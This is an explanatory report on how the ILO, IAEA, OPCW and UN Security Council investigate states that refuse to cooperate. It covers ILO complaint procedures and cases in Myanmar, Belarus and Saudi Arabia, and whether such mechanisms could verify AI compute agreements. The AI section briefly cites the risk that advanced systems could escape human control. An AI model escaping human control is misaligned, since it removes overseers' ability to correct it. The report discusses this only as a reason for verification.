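# International Investigation of States That Refuse to Cooperate, and Whether It Could Verify AI Development

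## What it means to investigate a state against its will

International organizations sometimes investigate governments that refuse to take part. A typical case begins when other governments, a trade union or an inspectorate's own staff suspect that a state is breaking an agreement, such as one on forced labour or chemical weapons. The organization asks to send investigators, but the government refuses them visas, withholds records and keeps witnesses from talking to them.

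Depending on its rules, the organization can still open a case when a state refuses to cooperate, interview people who have left the country, collect documents and satellite images, and publish a conclusion. It has no force of its own to enter a site, and its right to ask for entry depends on what the state agreed to, often decades before the dispute. An inquiry that goes ahead without the state's present cooperation is a compelled investigation. The word "compelled" is a little misleading, since the compulsion nearly always comes from a promise the state made earlier by treaty.

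### Consent given earlier

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* of 1969 sets out the general rules for treaties. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 34, it creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it unless that state consents, and Article 35 requires the state to accept any obligations expressly and in writing. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a scholarly commentary on the matching article of a later convention, describes the consent rule as a fundamental principle of international law. According to the commentary, the drafters hardly disputed the principle itself but argued about its consequences and exceptions.

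One exception, under Article 38 of the 1969 convention, is that a treaty rule can come to bind states outside the treaty as customary law, the unwritten law formed by what states consistently do and accept as binding. This probably helps with prohibitions more than with procedures. A ban on some weapon could become custom, but it is much harder to see how a particular agency's right to visit a particular factory could.

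Under the convention, a party may not cite its domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty, so a new secrecy statute does not cancel an earlier commitment to admit inspectors. A treaty is also void if other states obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force, so consent to inspections obtained that way is not valid.

A state may also accept inspection, but not by an international body. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, used a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties with many parties used an institution's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time, roughly ten times the rate in two-party treaties. They suggest this is partly because hundreds of states cannot easily organize inspections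 of one another, and partly because a government finds it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as a rival's accusation.

### Never joined, refusing, or leaving

The phrase "non-consenting state" covers three legal positions, and an investigating body has very different prospects in each.

A state that never joined an agreement is not bound by its procedures. For example, suppose the UN receives allegations about trade-union rights in a country that belongs to the UN but not to the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for working conditions. Under a procedure that the ILO (2023) sets out, those allegations go to the commission that examines such cases only if the government consents. If it declines, the UN's Economic and Social Council considers what else it might do to protect those rights, which is much weaker than an inquiry.

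Joining can also be partial. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not become a party, but this duty does not require it to admit investigators. Membership of an organization does not always expose a state to complaints either. Under the ILO's *Constitution of the International Labour Organization* (2021), one member can file a complaint against another only over a labour convention that both have ratified.

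A member state that refuses to cooperate is still bound by its earlier consent. ILO members, for instance, have agreed that when a complaint is referred to a commission of inquiry, they will hand over all the relevant information they possess, whether or not the complaint concerns them. A government under investigation that withholds its files therefore breaks a second commitment, in addition to the one it is accused of breaking. The investigators still have legal authority to proceed, but they must do so without the evidence in those files.

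How much investigators can verify varies with how much the state cooperates. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs safeguards, the checks by which it verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (Arms Control Law, 2013) quotes an IAEA report from a period when Iran was giving the agency only part of the cooperation it wanted. The agency was still verifying the nuclear material Iran had declared, at the sites it had declared. But Iran was not implementing its Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement with wider inspection rights, so the agency was "unable to provide credible assurance" that no undeclared material or activities existed and could not conclude that everything in the country was peaceful.

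A departing state's remaining obligations depend on when it leaves and how the exit clause is worded. A member leaving the ILO must give two years' notice and pay what it owes, and the labour conventions it has ratified continue to bind it for as long as those conventions provide. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, by contrast, remains in force only while the state belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, so the inspection agreement ends once a state completes its withdrawal from that treaty.

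Where a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows a party to withdraw only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so. The party must give at least twelve months' notice. Once withdrawal takes effect, it releases the state from future performance but does not undo rights, obligations or legal situations that arose under the treaty beforehand. There is therefore a decent argument that a state cannot erase an old violation by withdrawing. Whether anyone still has the right to look for evidence of that violation depends on the particular treaty.

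### Four different powers

A body's "power to investigate" can mean the power to open an inquiry, to enter the state's territory, to state a finding, or to impose a consequence. Most bodies hold one of these powers without the others.

The ILO's Governing Body, its executive council, can appoint a commission of inquiry without the accused government's agreement, and the ILO publishes the commission's findings. But the ILO Constitution contains no express right to enter the country, and if the government ignores the recommendations, the Governing Body can only recommend further action to the ILO's conference of members. The IAEA has routine access to declared nuclear sites and needs the state's agreement for access beyond that, though its Board of Governors can call on the state to act in urgent cases. The Board can also find that the agency is unable to verify that no material has gone missing,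 and can then use the reports and measures available under the agency's Statute. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can request a short-notice challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and that member must permit it. The OPCW's Executive Council then considers whether a violation occurred and what to do about it. UN human-rights commissions have weaker powers. The Charter of the United Nations lets the General Assembly initiate studies, make recommendations and set up subsidiary organs, so a commission can begin work and report without the state's consent, but the articles that grant these powers include no right of entry and no penalty.

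A refusal affects these powers unevenly. It does not stop an inquiry from opening if the rules let others open it. But it almost completely prevents entry, because even the OPCW's strong right of entry depends on the host fulfilling its duty to admit inspectors. If the host breaches that duty, the inspectors still cannot get in.

A state's refusal is less of an obstacle to findings, though it may change their content. An ILO commission's task is to make findings on every question of fact relevant to the dispute. The IAEA Board may instead find that the agency cannot verify what it needs to, which describes the limits of the evidence without accusing the state. OPCW inspectors must assess in their final report how much access and cooperation they received, so the report records any obstruction alongside the facts they established.

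Other governments mostly decide the consequences and, less obviously, whether an investigation begins at all. Even strong inspection rights don't help if no government is willing to request an inquiry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have historically not used formal challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a great power as its patron.

### The Security Council and the veto

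The UN Security Council, which has fifteen members and primary responsibility for international peace and security, is the exception to much of this. Under Article 34 of the Charter, it may investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction, to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace. If the Council then finds a threat to the peace, it can decide on measures such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations, and it can authorize military action if those are inadequate. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions.

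The Security Council can bind a state that never joined the arms or labour agreement at issue, even if that state objects. This power still rests on a promise each government made when it joined the UN. The Charter goes slightly further in one respect, because it directs the UN to ensure that non-members also follow the Charter's principles so far as peace and security require. A government may object that an inquiry interferes in its domestic affairs, but the Charter's general protection against such interference does not apply to enforcement measures.

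The Council has seldom stated the duty to obey directly. The United Nations' record of practice for 1985 to 1999 lists only four resolutions that explicitly invoked Article 25, and in three of them the Council stressed Iraq's obligation to comply.

The veto limits what the Security Council can do. A substantive decision needs nine votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. Procedural decisions need only nine votes from any members, but the Charter doesn't list which decisions count as procedural.

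The Council's voting rules also differ for investigation and enforcement. When it votes under Chapter VI of the Charter, which covers peaceful settlement and includes the power to investigate, a member that is party to the dispute must abstain. Chapter VII, which covers binding enforcement, has no such rule. As the Charter is written, a permanent member would have to abstain from a vote on an inquiry into its own dispute but could veto any sanctions that followed. An ally with a permanent seat could veto either, if it is not a party to the dispute.

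### Why the question arises for AI

Some researchers now ask whether states could make, and check, agreements on the development of artificial intelligence. Most proposals for such agreements concern compute, the computing power that trains or runs AI systems. In a training run, a large number of chips process data for weeks or months, adjusting an AI model's internal numbers as they go. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers. The total is the number of chips, times the operations each one performs per second, times the number of seconds. Suppose 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second in practice. Over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days, so the number of chips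 in a building is not enough to determine the size of a run that took place there.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), explains why states might want rules on the largest AI computing runs. Advanced systems could escape human control or make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, and these dangers would affect rival countries alike. But no government wants to hold back while its rivals continue. A rule might cap the number of operations used to train a model, or require certain safety tests before anyone deploys it widely. The paper focuses on uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes smaller projects. If states had to declare such use, a verifying body could check whether the declared computing was what the state claimed, and whether the state had left out other computing in known or hidden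 data centers. Baker and colleagues caution that even a perfectly verified limit might be the wrong one, since the number of operations is only a proxy for danger.

They also suggest that an agreement could define refusing to cooperate as a violation, much as an ILO member already breaches its duties by keeping a file closed. That would work against a state that had joined the agreement. A state that had a large stock of chips but never signed would not be in violation, and if that state were the United States or China, it could veto any attempt by the Security Council to impose the rules on it.

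## How an ILO complaint becomes a commission of inquiry

Articles 26 to 34 of the *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919) set out the process from a complaint to a commission of inquiry and what follows the commission's report. ILO members have amended the Constitution several times, and a 1946 amendment changed what can happen to a government that ignores the result.

### Who can complain

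A member state can file a complaint against another over a convention that both have ratified. The Governing Body can also start a case, either on its own initiative or after a complaint from a delegate to the International Labour Conference, the ILO's annual assembly.

This procedure is unusual because any delegate to the Conference can file a complaint. Each member sends four delegates: two for the government, one for the country's employers and one for its workers. A union official or an employer can therefore start a case against a state that no government has accused. Governments often have reasons not to accuse one another, such as trade, alliances and the fear of a complaint in return, and union officials have fewer such reasons. According to *Complaints Under Article 26 Regarding Violations of ILO Conventions*, a guide from the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), 25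 worker delegates filed a complaint about forced labour in Myanmar in June 1996, and 13 filed one about the treatment of trade unionists in Zimbabwe in June 2008. Both complaints led to commissions.

The rule that both states must have ratified the convention appears only in the paragraph on complaints by states. A worker delegate can therefore file a complaint even if the delegate's own country has not ratified the convention, as long as the accused state has.

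A government nominates its country's worker delegate, but it must choose someone in agreement with the most representative unions, and the Conference can reject an improperly chosen delegate by a two-thirds vote. These rules probably do little to keep the delegate independent in a country that has no free unions. Even then, worker delegates from other countries can file the complaint, and the accused government has no say in choosing them.

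A trade union cannot file a complaint under Article 26 in its own name, so it has to work through a delegate. It can, however, make a "representation" itself under Article 24, a milder procedure. The Governing Body may then ask the government for a statement and, if it gets no satisfactory answer, publish the representation along with any reply.

### From complaint to report

When a complaint arrives, the Governing Body may send it to the accused government for a reply. If the government doesn't reply within a reasonable time, or its reply is unsatisfactory, the Governing Body may appoint a commission of three independent members. It may also appoint one without contacting the government first. The government has a right to notice of the Governing Body's discussion and can send a representative to take part, but it cannot stop the case by refusing to reply.

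The word "may" is important here, because nothing in Article 26 obliges the Governing Body to appoint a commission, however strong the evidence.

Once the Governing Body refers a complaint to a commission, Article 27 requires every member to hand over all relevant information. This duty covers only information that governments already possess, and the article sets no deadline or penalty. During the Zimbabwe inquiry, according to FIDH, the commission invited neighbouring states to present what they knew, and none of them provided anything substantive.

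Articles 26 to 34 don't let a commission enter a country without the government's consent, seize documents or make witnesses appear. Commissions normally do much of their work inside the country, but Myanmar refused to let the 1997 commission in, so it took evidence in Geneva and in other countries in the region.

Two other provisions come close to granting a power of entry. Article 10 allows the Conference or the Governing Body to order "special investigations" by the ILO's staff, even without a complaint or a ratified convention, but it doesn't mention access. Article 40 gives the ILO whatever privileges and immunities it needs in each member's territory to fulfil its purposes, and leaves the details to a separate agreement. It is more naturally read as protecting officials whom a state has already admitted, though a lawyer might argue that it implies a right to visit.

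The commission then writes a report under Article 28 with its findings of fact, the steps it recommends, and when the government should take them by. The Director-General, who heads the ILO's staff, sends the report to the Governing Body and the governments concerned, and must have it published. The accused government therefore cannot keep the findings confidential.

### Three months to answer

Each government concerned has three months to tell the Director-General whether it accepts the recommendations. A government that does not accept them must also say whether it proposes to take the complaint to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states. The Court can confirm, change or reverse the commission's findings or recommendations, and its decision is final. According to FIDH, no government has ever used this appeal, even when it disagreed with the commission.

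A government can also reject the report without appealing. Articles 29 to 32 contain no penalty for this, but the recommendations don't lapse. Article 33 applies when a member fails to carry them out in the time specified, whether or not it accepted them. The Governing Body may then propose to the Conference whatever action it considers "wise and expedient" to make the government comply.

The original wording, in the 1919 Constitution (Part XIII of the Treaty of Versailles), was harsher. A commission's report could name economic measures it considered appropriate against a defaulting government, and other members could take those measures if the government still failed to act. The Conference amended the Constitution on 9 October 1946, according to the Parliament of Australia's *International Labour Organisation Act 1947* (1947), which approved the new text for Australia. The amendment took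 effect in April 1948.

The present wording does not rule out economic measures. But a panel of independent experts no longer tells governments which sanctions would be justified. The Governing Body and the Conference now decide, and many of their voting members represent governments with their own trade to protect. It is hard to know how much this change weakened enforcement in practice. The first commission of inquiry dates from 1961, after the wording changed, so governments never had a chance to use the older power.

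The Conference decides most matters by a simple majority of the votes cast, and Article 33 sets no higher threshold. No state has a veto there, unlike in the UN Security Council.

Under Article 34, the government may at any time tell the Governing Body that it has done what the commission recommended, and ask for a new commission to verify this. The duty to share information and the right to appeal to the Court apply again. If the new commission agrees with the government, the Governing Body must recommend at once that the action under Article 33 end. Only the defaulting government can make this request, so a state that kept investigators out has a reason to let them in later, when it wants the measures lifted.

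### Ratified conventions, and the exception for trade unions

A complaint can reach a commission of inquiry only under conventions that the accused state has ratified. A state that has ratified nothing on a subject still owes the ILO periodic reports on its law and practice. In November 2025 the Governing Body accepted a complaint against Saudi Arabia under three conventions, on forced labour, wages and discrimination, but refused it under two that Saudi Arabia had not ratified. Those two were No. 143, on migrant workers, and No. 155, on occupational safety, although the complaint was largely about migrant workers in dangerous conditions.

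The ILO has tried to get around this limit for trade-union rights in two ways. In 1950 it set up the Fact-Finding and Conciliation Commission on Freedom of Association, a body of independent experts. This commission, mentioned earlier, needs a state's consent to examine it if the state has not ratified the relevant conventions. It has heard only about half a dozen cases.

In 1951 the Governing Body created a Committee on Freedom of Association from among its own members, at first to sort complaints before they went to the commission. Few governments agreed to have their cases referred there, and the Committee began to examine the substance of complaints itself. It can do so without the state's consent, and even if the state hasn't ratified the relevant conventions, on the grounds that a state accepts the principle of freedom of association, which the Constitution's preamble mentions, when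 it joins the ILO. Unions can complain to the Committee directly, and it has handled more than 3,000 cases.

The contrast is a fairly strong argument against asking for consent case by case, since an accused government can decline. But the Committee's conclusions carry less weight. Article 33 refers only to recommendations from a commission of inquiry and decisions of the International Court of Justice, so a government that ignores the Committee does not face action under that article.

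### How the Governing Body filters complaints

Commissions of inquiry are rare. A FIDH guide counts around 35 complaints and 14 commissions in the ILO's history. That would make the commission on Nicaragua, whose members the Governing Body appointed in June 2025, the fifteenth, but the number is approximate because the guide is undated and partly out of date. Some complaints come to nothing, while others lead to a lesser response, such as a special representative.

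The Governing Body has 56 members: 28 for governments, 14 for employers and 14 for workers. States "of chief industrial importance" permanently hold ten of the government seats, but they have no veto. If all 14 worker members want a commission, they still need 15 more votes for a majority of the full body. According to FIDH, a commission in practice needs strong support from all three groups, and complainants may do better to try other procedures first.

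The ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026) shows how this worked over one year. In the spring of 2026, the Governing Body closed a complaint against Chile without appointing a commission. The ILO had handled two earlier complaints of the same kind through its regular supervision of ratified conventions, so the Governing Body did the same with this one and sent the allegations about trade-union rights to the Committee on Freedom of Association. The Governing Body postponed its decision on Guatemala to November 2026 and asked the government to intensify its efforts in the meantime, with technical help from the ILO.

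The Governing Body also gave Bangladesh more time. The government was following an agreed road map in response to a complaint about labour inspection and trade-union rights, and had adopted an ordinance amending its labour law after talks with employers and unions. The Governing Body noted the progress, asked for another report at its March 2027 session, and put off any decision on the complaint to that session "or a subsequent session".

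An open complaint can therefore put pressure on a government without an investigation, since the Governing Body can still appoint a commission if reforms stall. Bangladesh's ordinance is some evidence that this works, though other pressures may have contributed. But there is no fixed limit on how long the Governing Body can postpone the decision, and until a commission begins work, no independent panel establishes the facts.

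### The complaint against Saudi Arabia

The case against Saudi Arabia began in June 2025, when trade unions from 36 countries, including Ghana, Nigeria and Senegal, asked for a commission of inquiry into the abuse of migrant workers (Africanews, *African trade unions want Saudi Arabia probed for worker abuse, racism*, 2025). On the same day in Geneva, the ILO signed a renewed working agreement with the Saudi government. The unions could not formally submit the complaint themselves, so worker delegates did.

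Amnesty International summarizes the allegations as forced labour, wage theft, physical and sexual abuse and systemic racism, with accounts of workers locked in homes and made to work 18 to 20 hours a day. Many of the accounts concern the kafala system, under which a migrant's right to live and work in the country depends on a sponsor.

In January 2026 the Saudi government asked the Governing Body to dismiss the complaint. It cited recent labour reforms, raised procedural objections, and challenged testimony from witnesses whose names the complaint withheld. Six human-rights organizations, including Amnesty, answered in a joint statement, Human Rights Watch's *ILO: Don't Let Saudis Dismiss Workers' Rights Complaint* (2026). They argued that the government had offered no credible data that the reforms were working. They also defended the witnesses' anonymity, arguing that workers under the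 sponsorship system had good reason to fear reprisals. They noted that the government had named the leader of one of the African unions behind the complaint in its reply.

The objection to anonymous testimony has some merit, since a government can hardly check a claim about an unnamed employer and an unnamed worker. But dismissing the complaint would have left the witnesses' accounts untested. The difficulty of checking them is a reason to appoint a commission, which could question the witnesses itself and judge how reliable they are.

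At its session of March and April 2026, the Governing Body postponed the matter to November and encouraged the parties to continue their dialogue. Human Rights Watch's *UN Experts Sound Alarm Over Saudi Arabia’s Abusive Labor Governance System* (2026) described this as deferring Saudi Arabia's request to dismiss the complaint, and reported that migrant workers still faced widespread abuse despite several rounds of reform.

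On 18 November 2026 Saudi Arabia signed a five-year agreement on labour rights, covering areas including recruitment, wages, access to justice, safety and domestic workers (Ahiuma-Young, 2026, *Saudi Arabia agrees to five-year labour reforms*). The African regional organization of the International Trade Union Confederation, which had led the complaint, welcomed the agreement as the culmination of the process the complaint began. It also warned that the text lacked adequate guarantees of freedom of association and worker representation. The organization called the agreement "a useful starting point" and "not the end of the struggle" (Nigerian Tribune, *Saudi Arabia yields to labour pressure, signs workers' rights framework*).

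Both newspaper reports rely on a statement from an organization with an interest in presenting the complaint as a success, and it is too early to know whether employers will pay or treat workers better. Still, the complaint seems to have drawn a commitment from a government that had tried to have it dismissed ten months earlier. The agreement contains no finding on the allegations and nothing like the published report that Article 29 would have required from a commission.

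## What followed when governments rejected the ILO's findings

The Conference has used Article 33 three times against governments that did not carry out a commission's recommendations: Myanmar in 2000, Belarus in 2023 and Myanmar again in 2025. Guides that mention only the 2000 case are out of date.

Each time, the Conference asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with the country and let each decide what to change. The US-ASEAN Business Council, an association of American companies that do business in Southeast Asia, describes the possible responses as non-binding and says they include diplomatic and reputational pressure. A resolution's effect therefore depends on who acts on it and what other pressure the country's government is under.

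### Myanmar, 2000 to 2013

In 1998 a commission of inquiry found that Myanmar's military government was using forced labour on a wide scale. It told the government to stop the practice, to punish officials who continued it, and, by May 1999, to change the laws that allowed it. That month the government ordered officials not to use their powers under two colonial-era laws, but the forced labour went on. In June the Conference responded with measures the ILO could take on its own, ending most technical assistance to Myanmar and most invitations to ILO meetings.

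In its Article 33 resolution of June 2000, the Conference recommended that governments, employers and unions review their relations with Myanmar and make sure that the authorities could not use those relations to continue forced labour. It asked the Director-General to put a similar request to other international organizations, and it asked the UN's Economic and Social Council to discuss the matter. It also decided that one of its committees would hold a special sitting on Myanmar at each annual session.

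The measures were to begin on 30 November 2000 unless the government had made enough progress. The deadline seems to have had some effect, because in October the government issued a second order making officials who imposed forced labour liable to criminal punishment. The Governing Body considered this insufficient and let the measures take effect.

Over the next few years the government, which had kept the commission out in 1997, gradually let the ILO in. An ILO team visited in 2001, and in 2002 the government agreed to a permanent liaison officer in Yangon. But the officer could not punish anyone, and people who reported forced labour took a serious risk. In January 2005 a court jailed two local officials after a villager, Su Su Nway, brought a case against them for forced labour. In October another court jailed her for insulting officials. That year the government also threatened to leave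 the ILO.

In February 2007 the government agreed to a complaints mechanism. A victim could go to the liaison officer, who assessed the complaint in confidence and passed credible cases to the authorities for investigation. The government promised not to retaliate against people who complained. Many cases concerned children the army had recruited, and the army discharged some of them. The Governing Body was considering at the time whether to involve the International Court of Justice, which probably made the government more willing to sign.

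Larger changes came after a nominally civilian government took office in 2011. It legalized trade unions, replaced the colonial-era laws and agreed with the ILO on a plan to end forced labour by 2015. The Conference lifted or suspended most of its measures in June 2012 and lifted the rest in June 2013.

It is hard to say how much of this the ILO caused. Some of the most important sanctions came before both the commission's report and the resolution. In 1997 the European Union withdrew Myanmar's trade preferences because of forced labour, and the United States banned new American investment there. The United States banned imports from Myanmar in 2003, after an attack on the convoy of the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi. Thailand, China and India kept trading with Myanmar, and its gas exports to Thailand gave the government a large income that Western sanctions did not affect.

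The ILO had more influence over when the sanctions would end. Under the 2003 law, one condition for lifting the import ban was that the United States find, after consulting the ILO, that the government no longer systematically violated workers' rights. The European Union restored its trade preferences in 2013, once the Conference had recognized Myanmar's progress. A government that wanted access to these markets therefore had a reason to satisfy the ILO.

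The liaison office and the complaints mechanism are the clearest results of the ILO's pressure, since the ILO negotiated both. It deserves much less credit for the political opening. The generals had announced their own plan in 2003 for a controlled return to elections, and they wrote a constitution in 2008 that protected the army's power. The ILO's pressure and the political opening probably both contributed to the fall in forced labour after 2011, because the new government wanted to end its isolation and the ILO had staff in the country and specific requests to make.

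### Belarus, 2004 to 2026

A commission reported in 2004 that Belarus was violating its workers' rights to organize and bargain collectively. The Conference waited nineteen years, until 2023, to use Article 33 against Belarus, compared with two years in Myanmar's case.

One reason is that the Belarusian government kept talking to the ILO for much of that time and accepted an ILO mission in 2014, which made it easier for the Governing Body to keep asking for progress. The situation became much worse after the disputed presidential election of 2020 and the mass protests that followed. In 2022 the authorities arrested the leaders of the Belarusian Congress of Democratic Trade Unions (BKDP), the main independent union centre, and the Supreme Court dissolved the organization.

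The Governing Body took the first step towards Article 33 in March 2023. Scoop's *Belarus* reports that in the same month the Supreme Court rejected appeals by three BKDP officials and staff against their prison sentences. One of the three, Aliaksandr Yarashuk, was a member of the Governing Body.

In June the Conference adopted the resolution by 301 votes to 54. Social Europe's *ILO condemns Belarus’ violation of union rights* reports that more than 40 trade unionists had been sentenced by then, with terms of up to 15 years. The long delay did harm, because the independent unions that the commission had wanted to protect no longer legally existed in Belarus when the Conference acted.

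The Conference called on Belarus to admit an ILO mission urgently. It also invited governments, employers and unions to ensure that the Belarusian government could not exploit its relations with them to continue violating workers' rights, according to FIDH's *Belarus*. The Governing Body later asked for a special envoy and for talks with UN human rights bodies about a joint working group, according to a paper on the follow-up (ILO, 2025).

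The European Union had already withdrawn Belarus's trade preferences in 2007, citing the government's failure to carry out the 2004 recommendations. So other governments can act on a commission's report without waiting for Article 33. But losing the preferences did not persuade Belarus to comply. By 2023, Western governments had already imposed much heavier sanctions over the repression of 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so the resolution could add less pressure, at least from the governments most inclined to act on it.

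The government disputes that there is a labour issue. Salidarnast, an organization of exiled Belarusian trade unionists, reports that officials describe the jailed leaders as ordinary criminals and the BKDP as a political group in exile. Officials point to the pro-government union federation, which they say represents about four million workers, but its size is not evidence of free unions because the state has shut down the alternatives.

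The ILO's account of the Governing Body's work in 2025 and 2026 shows little change. In November 2025 the Governing Body noted that Belarus had again supplied no new information on the recommendations. It also noted the release of Yarashuk and another union leader, Mr Fiadynich, but both men had lost their passports and pensions. In March 2026 they still had neither, and the government had still not accepted a mission.

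According to Salidarnast, Yarashuk addressed the Governing Body online because he could not travel, and he called his release another form of repression. Salidarnast counted 20 union leaders and activists still in jail. The ILO had pressed for his release, but a more likely reason for it is that the United States was offering Belarus sanctions relief in return for freeing prisoners.

The Governing Body remains fairly united. Salidarnast reports that the body adopted one set of critical conclusions by 40 votes to 2, with 8 abstentions, after the special envoy said the authorities had refused to engage with him.

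In October 2026 exiled unionists from Belarus and Myanmar went to Oslo to meet Norway's ILO committee, which brings together the government, employers and unions. Nothing fundamental had changed inside Belarus, according to *Belarusian trade union representatives discuss implementation of ILO Article 33 in Oslo* (Bart, 2026). More than three years after the resolution, the delegation still wanted to discuss how a sympathetic government could put ILO decisions into practice.

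### Myanmar since June 2025

The army seized power in Myanmar in February 2021 and arrested trade unionists, among others. A new commission of inquiry reported in 2023 on violations of the conventions on freedom of association and forced labour. The Conference adopted its second Article 33 resolution on Myanmar on 5 June 2025, this time by consensus.

Fortify Rights' *International Labour Organization governing body adopts landmark measures to address abuses* (2025) called the resolution a clear roadmap but warned that "words are not enough". ITUC-Asia Pacific, a regional trade union organization, interpreted the resolution as covering goods, services, investment and any cooperation that might help to sustain repression or forced labour. In July the Director-General wrote to member states highlighting the resolution's main requests. Estonia's economics ministry, the Majandus- ja Kommunikatsiooniministeerium,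 holds a copy of the letter that begins with an invitation to coordinate action nationally, regionally and internationally.

Myanmar's labour ministry rejected the resolution the day after the vote. According to Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025), the ministry called it politically biased and said that it would not affect employers, workers or businesses. The ministry also warned that the measures could worsen the country's economic and labour conditions. This warning is hard to reconcile with the claim that the resolution would have no effect, but it is a fair concern, because if foreign companies leave, garment workers may lose their jobs long before any general loses income.

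The authorities have since made a few concessions. They freed three prominent labour activists in October 2025 and nine more in February 2026, according to the European Union's *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026). But the nine had been arrested only the year before, so their release mostly reversed a recent abuse. The commission had asked for the release of only one of the first three.

The Governing Body noted in March 2026 that these limited steps fell short of credible progress. Four months earlier, it had asked the authorities to make releases unconditional, without using a legal provision that lets them suspend a sentence and reimpose it later. It had also asked them not to restrict the ILO's bank account in the country and to resolve visa issues for ILO staff. The ILO still has an office in Myanmar, which gives it a source of information but also gives the authorities a way to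 put pressure on it.

There is little evidence of what other countries have done. In its March 2026 statement, the European Union reaffirmed its commitment to the resolution and said that no engagement with Myanmar should enable or prolong violations, but it named no new trade or financial measures. Three months later, *IndustriALL demands ILO cut funding to Myanmar junta over labour abuse* (Singsit, 2026) reported that IndustriALL, a global union federation, was still calling for more sanctions and an end to preferential trade agreements. At least some of those preferences were therefore probably still in place a year after the vote.

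Some governments have moved closer to Myanmar's military authorities. The army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, became president after elections in December 2025 and January 2026 that the European Union said lacked credibility. Human Rights Watch's *ASEAN* (2026) reports that several governments in the region have since hosted him. This weakens the resolution considerably, because Myanmar's neighbours have more influence over its trade than most of the governments that criticize it in Geneva.

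The ILO has no authority to punish members that do nothing, but it can ask them what they have done. The Governing Body invited members to report by 21 September 2026 on any measures they had taken over Myanmar. Houngbo (2026), the Director-General, also wrote to every member state in July 2026 about the follow-up to an Article 33 resolution, and asked governments to collect information from their employers and unions. Such requests may embarrass some governments into acting, and they make it easier to see which governments have nothing to report.

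The ILO is also setting up a mechanism to document violations of freedom of association and forced labour in Myanmar. The European Union expects it to help companies check their supply chains and to inform the Governing Body's decisions. Unlike the 2007 complaints mechanism, it does not seem to rely on Myanmar's authorities to investigate, so they will find it harder to block, but it is less able to get a particular person released.

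Unions have continued to bring cases. Aung Naing reported in November 2026 that the Confederation of Trade Unions Myanmar had filed a complaint about the regime's demands for taxes and remittances (*Myanmar labour union files ILO complaint over junta’s tax and remittance demands*). The ILO is due to consider the complaint in early 2027.

### Venezuela's partial movement

The ILO can also respond to a rejected report by negotiating instead of invoking Article 33. Employers' delegates filed a complaint against Venezuela in 2015, and in 2019 the commission reported violations of the conventions on minimum wages, freedom of association and consultation with employers and unions. The government rejected the recommendations. The Governing Body repeatedly discussed possible measures but kept negotiating, and the government eventually agreed to a plan of action under which officials, employers and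 unions would meet in a Social Dialogue Forum.

This brought Venezuela back into talks without requiring it to admit that the commission was right. But the government could attend meetings and change very little. In November 2025, according to the ILO, the Governing Body deplored the lack of progress and expressed deep concern at setbacks. It urged the government to hold the Forum's fifth session as soon as possible and to use the agreed method for setting the minimum wage. There was still no arrangement for an ILO adviser on social dialogue.

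By the following March the government had announced a Forum session for late April and begun consultations on the 2026 minimum wage. It had also released several trade union leaders since January. The Governing Body welcomed the releases but regretted the lack of progress on the recommendations and asked for an updated plan.

It is difficult to credit the ILO with the releases, which came in the weeks after US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. The plan of action may still have been useful, because it gave the new leadership commitments to resume. But it had produced little in the years it had existed, and Maduro's capture is the simpler explanation for the sudden progress.

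### Withdrawal from the ILO

A government can also respond to an inquiry by giving notice that it will leave the ILO. Poland did this in November 1984, after a commission reported on its treatment of the independent trade union Solidarity, which the authorities had banned under martial law. Poland had refused to cooperate with the commission. It later took the notice back.

Solidarity regained its legal status in 1989. Its leader, Lech Wałęsa, later said that the commission had contributed significantly to the return of democracy. He was not a neutral witness, and changes in the Soviet Union and Poland's own economic crisis also mattered a great deal. Still, the case suggests that a notice of withdrawal need not be final.

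A state that gives notice of withdrawal remains a full member for two years, so during that time the Governing Body can still appoint a commission and the state must still supply information.

A state that leaves the ILO is still bound by the conventions it has ratified because each is a separate treaty with its own exit clause. These clauses usually allow a state to withdraw only during one year in every ten, and its obligations continue for a year after it gives notice.

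Nicaragua shows how this works. It gave notice in February 2025, so its membership is due to end in February 2027. The following month, the Governing Body set up a commission of inquiry into Nicaragua's compliance with four conventions. These are the conventions' next exit periods:

| Convention | Subject | Next period for giving notice |
|---|---|---|
| No. 144 | Consultation with employers and unions | May 2028 to May 2029 |
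| No. 111 | Discrimination | June 2030 to June 2031 |
| No. 87 | Freedom of association | July 2030 to July 2031 |
| No. 98 | Collective bargaining | July 2031 to July 2032 |

Nicaragua will owe its workers the same rights in 2028 as it does now, whether or not it is still an ILO member. The European Union reminded Nicaragua of this at the Governing Body in March 2026 and asked it to reconsider its withdrawal.

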